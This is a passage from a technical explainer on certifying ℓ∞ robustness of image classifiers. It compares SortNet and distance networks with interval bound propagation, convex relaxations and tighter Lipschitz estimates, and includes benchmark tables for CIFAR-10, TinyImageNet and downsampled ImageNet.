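| Distance, new loss | 98.93 / 97.95 | 98.56 / 93.20 | 60.61 / 54.12 | 54.30 / 40.06 |
| SortNet | 99.01 / 98.14 | 98.46 / 93.40 | 65.96 / 56.67 | 54.84 / 40.39 |
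| SortNet + perceptron | – | – | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.13 / 39.99 |

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the four certified accuracies are all above 92% and differ by less than a point, while the MaxMin network reaches 2%. The designs differ more on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where the best SortNet certifies 56.94% of the test images, compared with 54.12% for the best distance network. The SortNet's accuracy on unaltered images is also 7 points higher. At 8/255 the gap in certified accuracy is smaller, with 40.39% for SortNet and 40.06% for the distance network.

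That last difference is 33 of the 10,000 test images, about as much as two runs of the same method might differ. Zhang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.37 points over five runs of the distance network with λ fixed at 0.02. Their 40.06% is the median of eight runs. They also trained SortNet eight times in each setting, but they report those medians separately from the main results, so the 40.39% may come from a better run than the median. At the larger radius, the new loss contributed nearly 7 points, and sorting probably added nothing measurable.

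It is less clear why sorting helps more at 2/255. Zhang and colleagues had noted that distance networks are harder to optimize and generalize less well when ε is small, because the Lipschitz constraint helps less there. The random masks might help with both problems, which would be consistent with the large gain on unaltered images.

A loose certificate explains very few of the images that SortNet fails to certify. At 2/255, SortNet keeps 57.03% accuracy under a 100-step gradient attack, 0.4 points above its certified accuracy. At 8/255, the gap is 1.1 points. Computing the exact robust radius of every image would therefore raise certified accuracy by at most these amounts. The converted certificate for the ℓ2 network BRONet left a gap of 26 points at 2/255. SortNet's difficulty is learning an accurate enough function. The model used at 2/255 misclassifies about a third of unaltered CIFAR-10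 images, while BRONet misclassifies fewer than a fifth.

The practical version of SortNet also trains faster than the distance network. On one graphics card, an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 14.0 seconds, compared with 18.9. SortNet is slower at certifying the whole test set, taking 8.0 seconds compared with 1.7, presumably because the masks replace the sorting only during training.

### Larger datasets

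TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The reduced version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images, each shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Both experiments use a radius of only 1/255. The cells again give accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy, in percent.

| Network | TinyImageNet | ImageNet, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance + perceptron | 21.82 / 16.31 | – |
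| Distance, new loss | 12.57 / 11.04 | – |
| SortNet + perceptron | 24.17 / 17.92 | 13.48 / 9.02 |
| Larger SortNet + perceptron | 25.69 / 18.18 | 14.79 / 9.54 |

The new loss, which worked well on CIFAR-10, does badly on TinyImageNet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it does not suit tasks with many classes. But the comparison does not isolate the loss, because only the network trained with it lacks a perceptron. A last layer of distance neurons may itself be poor at separating 200 classes.

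The larger SortNet takes roughly three to four times as much computation to train as the smaller one and gains about half a percentage point on ImageNet. Training it took four days on two graphics cards. Zhang and colleagues expect further gains from larger models, though two sizes are too few to show a trend. Certificates are looser on ImageNet, where the larger network has 11.93% accuracy under attack and 9.54% certified accuracy. Some of this gap may come from the interval bounds in the perceptron.

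### Later networks

More recent Lipschitz architectures mostly target the ℓ2 norm, and they do not beat these ℓ∞ results. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy, converted from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, is at least one percentage point below that of SortNet with a perceptron. At 8/255, BRONet's accuracy under attack is about half of SortNet's certified accuracy.

Ordinary networks outperform SortNet only at the smaller radius. At 2/255, the directly certified network from the 2025 comparison with BRONet has a certified accuracy almost 6 points above that of the best SortNet. At 8/255, the networks trained with interval bounds are about 5 points below both SortNet and the distance network with the new loss.

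## Ordinary networks certified by other means

The limit on OR applies to certificates that multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants, not to the predictions. Another way to avoid the limit is therefore to certify ordinary networks, with unconstrained weights, using a different calculation. Most of these calculations bound the scores over the cube of allowed perturbations around one image, whereas a Lipschitz constant bounds the slope everywhere.

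### Interval bounds and the maximum of two numbers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives each pixel the interval from x_j − ε to x_j + ε and then computes an interval for every unit, layer by layer. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the upper ends of inputs with positive weights and the lower ends of inputs with negative weights. The lower bound does the opposite. For a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval. The prediction is safe if the predicted class's lower bound exceeds every other class's upper bound. The calculation takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

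IBP certifies every image that the layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound certifies. Suppose the intervals entering a layer extend at most s from the values at the unperturbed image. After the weighted sums, the intervals extend at most s times the largest absolute row sum of the weight matrix, and a ReLU never lengthens them. At the output, they extend at most ε times the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which is the change the Lipschitz bound allows. IBP is often tighter because it uses each unit's own weights and accounts for ReLUs that stay off throughout the cube.

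It still loses information when it adds terms that depend on the same inputs. Take the maximum of two numbers between −ε and ε, written as

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2.

The maximum of two numbers is their average plus half their absolute difference. If both numbers lie between −ε and ε, so does their average, and half their absolute difference lies between 0 and ε. Adding these intervals gives an upper bound of 2ε, although the true maximum never exceeds ε. The bound is loose because adding the intervals ignores how the two terms depend on each other. The average reaches ε only when both numbers equal ε, and then their difference is 0. The error compounds when the maximum of many inputs is computed in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. If all inputs share the same interval, each round makes the interval 1.5 times as wide, so for 1,024 inputs the final interval is about 58 times as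 wide as it should be.

### A network for OR that interval bounds can certify

This failure comes from one way of building the maximum, and OR does not need the maximum. Consider the scores

f_1(x) = ReLU(x_1 − 1/2) + … + ReLU(x_d − 1/2) and f_0(x) = 0.01.

At the all-zero input, every ReLU stays off for perturbations up to 1/2, so IBP computes f_1 = 0. If at least one coordinate is 1, the lower bound of f_1 is at least 1/2 − ε, which exceeds 0.01 for every ε below 0.49. IBP therefore certifies a radius of almost 0.49 at every Boolean input, for any d. For d = 784, the margin certificate of a standard Lipschitz network is at most 0.0006 on at least one Boolean input.

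The output row of this network sums to d. Dividing both scores by d turns it into a standard Lipschitz network without changing what IBP certifies, so the gain comes entirely from the certificate.

The same idea works for every Boolean function. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) use two ReLUs in sequence to build a clipped ramp that IBP bounds exactly. If each input passes through a ramp that is 0 below 0.49 and 1 above 0.51, no perturbation smaller than 0.49 changes any ramp's output at a Boolean input. The later layers then receive intervals of zero width, so IBP is exact whatever they compute.

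### Approximating any continuous function

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves a much more general result. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any error δ > 0, some finite ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region. The theorem limits neither the function's slope nor the network's weights.

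The proof cuts the function's range into thin slices and gives each slice its own subnetwork, which outputs 0 where the function is well below the slice and 1 where it is well above. On a given box, IBP returns exactly 1 for slices well below the function's minimum there and exactly 0 for slices well above its maximum. For the slices in between, it returns the interval from 0 to 1. Adding these intervals introduces little error, because nearly all of these subnetworks do output 1 at the function's maximum and 0 at its minimum. The only exceptions are the few for slices near the minimum or maximum.

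A universal approximation theorem does not show how to find the network. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, cite a later proof that two hidden layers are enough and a result that translating an arbitrary network into a form that IBP can analyse is NP-hard.

### Three points that interval bounds cannot fully certify

Mirman and colleagues also proved an impossibility theorem that seems to contradict the universal one. It concerns three points at −2, 0 and 2, where the middle point has a different label from the other two. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can change its prediction exactly at −1 and 1, which gives every point a robust radius of 1. But for every ReLU network, whatever its shape, IBP fails to prove the correct label on at least one closed interval inside (−3, −1), (−1, 1) or (1, 3).

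For ordinary feed-forward layers, a short argument shows why. Suppose IBP proves that a network f is positive on every such interval in the middle region and negative on those in the outer regions.

1. By continuity, f is 0 at −1 and 1. IBP's lower bound on the whole middle interval is then also 0, as is its upper bound on each outer interval.
2. The lower bound of a weighted sum assumes that every unit takes its worst value at the same time. Since f reaches this bound at both −1 and 1, every unit with a nonzero weight takes its worst value at both points, so it has the same value at −1 as at 1. The same reasoning on the outer intervals puts each of these units on one side of that value in the middle and on the other side outside.
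3. Because f is provably positive inside the middle region, at least one unit must provably be strictly on its side there. The same is true of the weighted sum that enters this unit's ReLU, so the argument applies again one layer earlier.
4. Eventually it reaches the input x, which cannot have the same value at −1 and 1.

The two theorems are consistent because only one allows a small error. A network whose interval bounds are within 0.01 of those of 1 − |x| certifies all three points at any radius below 0.99, and a more accurate approximation certifies them at 0.999. But no single network lets IBP certify them at every radius below 1.

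Depth matters more when the required radius is well below the limit. Mirman and colleagues consider k points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels 1 and −1, and networks that output exactly these labels at the points. With one hidden layer, IBP fails to certify radius α for at least one point once k reaches ⌈2/α⌉ + 5. For α = 0.5, this happens with nine points. Each change of direction in the network's graph requires ReLUs that stay active to one end of the line. Their slopes partly cancel in the function, but IBP adds their absolute values, so its intervals become too wide near one end.

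### Do distance networks have a fundamental advantage?

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues used the three-point theorem to argue that distance networks have a fundamental advantage over conventional ones. Their two-layer distance network certifies a whole training set at radius r if images of different classes are more than 2r apart. They wrote that IBP cannot achieve this for conventional networks, even on three points.

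The comparison doesn't hold as they state it. The three-point theorem requires regions that touch, whereas their own definition of separation leaves a gap between the cubes of radius r around images of different classes. A small construction, which is not from either paper, uses this gap. Suppose images of different classes are at least 2r apart and we want to certify some radius ε < r. For each training image z, take the detector

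h_z(x) = ReLU(1 − Σ_j [ReLU(x_j − z_j − ε) + ReLU(z_j − x_j − ε)] / (2(r − ε))).

- On the cube of radius ε around z, every inner ReLU is off, so IBP gives h_z = 1 exactly.
- An image of another class differs from z by at least 2r in some coordinate. On the cube of radius ε around that image, one inner ReLU is therefore at least 2r − 2ε, the sum is at least 1 after the division, and IBP gives h_z = 0 exactly.

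Let each class's score be the sum of its detectors' outputs. At every training image, IBP then gives a score of at least 1 for the correct class and exactly 0 for the others, so this ordinary ReLU network with two hidden layers has 100% certified accuracy on the training set.

For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106. With ε = 8/255, the inner ReLUs are divided by 0.15, which requires no extreme weights. The network has about 614 million nonzero weights, roughly four times as many as the two-layer distance network that stores the same images. Neither network would classify new images well.

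Distance networks do have a smaller advantage. One distance network certifies every radius below the separation radius r, while the ReLU construction needs a new network for each ε, with weights that grow without limit as ε approaches r. On the three points, the distance network certifies everything that IBP cannot. This advantage matters only when the required radius is almost equal to r, and the benchmark radii for CIFAR-10 are much smaller than r. The gap is smaller for MNIST at ε = 0.3, where r is 0.369, but IBP-trained networks already certify 93% of test images there.

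Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for the low certified accuracy of real networks. The detector construction counts against that explanation, at least for the training images. Zhang and colleagues said more cautiously in their conclusion that it was not known whether existing certification methods for conventional networks have a similar guarantee.

### Tighter relaxations of single neurons

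Other methods keep track of how units depend on the input. They replace each ReLU with a convex region that contains its graph, called a convex relaxation, and find the extreme outputs that the region allows. If the input v of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the triangle relaxation permits every output y that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

No relaxation that treats each neuron separately is tighter than the triangle relaxation. DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN, keeps only one of the triangle's two lower bounds and takes less computation.

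The triangle relaxation gives a tighter bound than IBP on the absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, IBP bounds each ReLU above by 1, so its upper bound for |x| is 2. The triangle relaxation bounds them above by (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which sum to 1, the true maximum of |x|.

Baader and colleagues asked which piecewise linear functions can be expressed by a ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly on every box. Their results for functions of a single input are below, along with the cases still open as of 2023.

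| Relaxation | Monotonic functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | No | No |
| DeepPoly | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Several neurons jointly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With two inputs, every relaxation of single neurons fails to bound the maximum exactly. The network b + ReLU(a − b) computes the maximum, and its true upper bound on the unit square is 1. IBP gives 2. The triangle relaxation bounds ReLU(a − b) above by (a − b + 1)/2, so its upper bound for the whole network is (a + b + 1)/2, which reaches 3/2 at the corner (1, 1).

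No other ReLU network that computes the maximum avoids this problem. Baader and colleagues consider a neighbourhood of a point where a = b, small enough that every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on the line a = b. They show that the relaxation of such a network is no tighter than that of a single ReLU plus a linear term. The only network of this simpler form that computes the maximum is the one above, so the bound is still inexact on a box centred on the line. They find this surprising because the maximum is monotonic, so evaluating it at two corners of the box gives its exact range.

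The theorem requires exact bounds, and the boxes where exactness fails may be tiny. Since these relaxations are at least as tight as IBP, the universal approximation theorem also holds for them, and their error on the maximum can be made arbitrarily small. A max-pooling layer removes this error for a single maximum of separate inputs, since IBP can take the maximum of the lower ends and of the upper ends.

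### Relaxing several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation describes the possible outputs of several ReLUs jointly. In the network b + ReLU(a − b), it can also use the value of b when bounding the ReLU. On the unit square this gives ReLU(a − b) ≤ 1 − b, and adding b gives the exact upper bound of 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) extends the calculation to the maximum of d inputs by comparing them one at a time, and needs to treat only one ReLU per layer this way.

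Even the tightest relaxation of whole layers fails for some networks. In one example, the early layers map a square of inputs to a set of pairs (u_1, u_2) that includes (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not (1, 1). The later layers compute |u_1 − 1| + |u_2 − 1|, which is at least 1 throughout the set. Any convex region containing (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where this expression is 0. The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0 instead of 1, and scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

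Relaxing several layers jointly does not solve the problem unless the relaxation covers the whole network. Mao and colleagues prove this for any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%. They take a network like the one above and separate its two parts with layers that copy their inputs, adding enough of these that no group of jointly relaxed layers spans both parts.

Mao and colleagues also prove that for any ReLU network and any convex input region bounded by flat faces, some other ReLU network computes the same function on that region and has exact bounds under the tightest layerwise relaxation. They contrast this with the failure of single-neuron relaxations on the maximum, but the theorem of Baader and colleagues requires one network to have exact bounds on every box, whereas Mao and colleagues fix the region first and then add layers that clip the output to its known range.

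Clipping the output also makes IBP exact on a fixed box. On the unit square, IBP bounds z = b + ReLU(a − b) between 0 and 2, so it bounds the clipped output 1 − ReLU(1 − z) between 0 and 1, which is the exact range. The maximum is better evidence for the strength of multi-neuron relaxations, because they bound its usual network, b + ReLU(a − b), exactly on every box. Clipping is not useful for certification, because one must already know the output range to choose the limits.

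Certifying an arbitrary network exactly requires splitting the problem into cases. Branch-and-bound chooses a ReLU that might be on or off, treats the two cases separately and repeats until the bounds settle each case. The number of cases can double with every uncertain ReLU. Mao and colleagues prove that the tightest layerwise relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron one in the worst case, and give an example where it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly. However, this relaxation takes a lot of computation for large networks. Brau and colleagues point out that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is both exact and fast on every network.

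### Better estimates of the Lipschitz constant

Another option is to keep the margin certificate but compute a tighter Lipschitz constant. The bound by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, mentioned earlier for |x|, is the largest sum of absolute partial derivatives over all on/off patterns of the hidden units. Finding it means trying every pattern with every choice of sign for the derivatives, which gives 2^(m+d) combinations for m hidden units and d inputs.

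A semidefinite program makes this search tractable by replacing each choice of +1 or −1 with a unit vector and each product of two choices with the dot product of their vectors. The result is an upper bound because choices of ±1 are a special case of unit vectors.

For x_2 + ReLU(x_1 − x_2), the partial derivatives are (1, 0) when the ReLU is on and (0, 1) when it is off. The search over patterns gives the correct constant, 1, while solving the semidefinite program by hand gives √2. If the scores for OR are the maximum and 1 minus the maximum, even the looser constant √2 certifies a radius of 1/(2√2), about 0.35, at all four Boolean inputs. The theorem limits standard Lipschitz networks with two inputs to a radius of 0.25.

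Chaining such bounds loses much of the advantage. In a tournament of 1,024 inputs, ten factors of √2 multiply to 32, which is no better than converting an ℓ2 guarantee at the input. A tighter bound has to treat more layers together, which takes more computation. For a network with 3,072 inputs and a single hidden layer of 5,120 units, the program optimizes a matrix with 8,193 rows and about 34 million distinct entries, while computing row sums takes only one pass over the weights.

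Local bounds cover only the cube of radius ε around one image, which is all a certificate at that radius requires. For example, the OR network with the threshold of 0.01 has a global Lipschitz constant of d, because all its ReLUs can be on together. Within a radius below 1/2 of a Boolean input with k ones, exactly k ReLUs are on, so the local constant is k. At that input f_1 equals k/2, and dividing its distance from the threshold by k gives a certified radius of at least 0.49 when k is at least 1. When k is 0, the local constant is 0 and the scores don't change within any radius below 1/2.

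The drawback is that the constant no longer depends on the network alone. It has to be computed again for each image, and it also depends on the radius, because the radius determines which ReLUs can switch. Zhang and colleagues expect networks certified with such methods to escape their impossibility results, but they leave open whether ordinary networks can reach good certified accuracy this way with a reasonable amount of computation.

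### What the trained networks certify

Certification works well only on networks trained for it. Certified training computes the loss from the worst scores that a relaxation allows, which favours weights that give tight bounds. Baader and colleagues report that training with IBP, the loosest relaxation, consistently gives better results than training with tighter ones. They cite work that attributes this to tighter relaxations producing loss functions that are harder to optimize. The leading methods in 2023 all built on IBP, although it reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

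The 2022 SortNet paper by Zhang and colleagues compared several ordinary networks on CIFAR-10. CAP trains with a convex relaxation, and CROWN-IBP combines IBP with the linear bounds of CROWN. COLT, by Balunović and Vechev, certifies networks with mixed-integer programming, which can give an exact answer given enough time. Each accuracy cell lists accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy, in percent.

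| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | Training, seconds per epoch | Certifying the test set, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 68.28 / 53.89 | 28.67 / 21.78 | 659 | 7,570 |
| IBP, 2018 version | 61.46 / 44.79 | 50.99 / 29.19 | 19 | 2.7 |
| IBP, 2021 version | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 70 | 4.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 45.98 / 33.06 | 87 | 7.0 |
| COLT | 78.4 / 60.5 | 51.7 / 27.5 | 252 | about 100,000 |

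SortNet's best certified accuracies, 56.94% and 40.39%, are higher than those of every IBP-trained network in the table at both radii. COLT scored 3.6 points higher than SortNet at 2/255, but it took more than a day to certify the test set, compared with eight seconds for SortNet.

Attack results suggest that SortNet's lead in certified accuracy at 2/255 came partly from how the networks were certified. Under a 100-step gradient attack, CROWN-IBP keeps 59.72% accuracy, almost 6 points more than IBP-style bounds can certify, while SortNet with a perceptron keeps 57.83%. The CROWN-IBP network may therefore have been the more robust of the two, and a better certification method might have shown this.

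At 8/255, a better certificate could not have changed the order, because accuracy under attack is 34.58% for CROWN-IBP and 31.27% for the 2018 version of IBP, both well below SortNet's certified accuracy. SortNet also classifies 54.84% of unaltered images correctly at this radius, more than any ordinary network in the table. COLT's accuracy on unaltered images falls by almost 27 points between the two radii, while SortNet's falls by 11. Training an ordinary network to have tight bounds over a large cube seems to reduce its accuracy more than building in a Lipschitz constant of 1 does. In an earlier comparison by Zhang and colleagues at 16/255, the best ordinary network has a certified accuracy of 24.48%, and the distance network has 29.04%.

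In the 2025 comparison by Lai, Huang and colleagues, the best certified accuracy for an ordinary network is 2.2 points above COLT's at 2/255, but only 0.3 points above that of the 2021 version of IBP at 8/255. By these figures, distance and sorting networks trail ordinary networks at the smaller radius and still lead at the larger one. The comparison was mainly about ℓ2 networks, so a stronger ordinary network could exist at either radius.

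The comparison on TinyImageNet at 1/255 is less clear. In 2022, the larger SortNet led the 2021 version of IBP by 18.18% to 17.64%. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that ordinary networks benefit most from later progress when the radius is small, so that lead probably hasn't lasted.

The networks being compared also differ in several other ways. The distance networks and SortNets are fully connected and make no use of the arrangement of pixels in an image, whereas ordinary image networks usually have convolutional layers. On TinyImageNet, the smaller SortNet took 39 seconds per epoch and the larger one took 156, compared with 284 for the 2021 version of IBP. A slower verifier can also raise an ordinary network's certified accuracy after training, but it could raise SortNet's only slightly on CIFAR-10.
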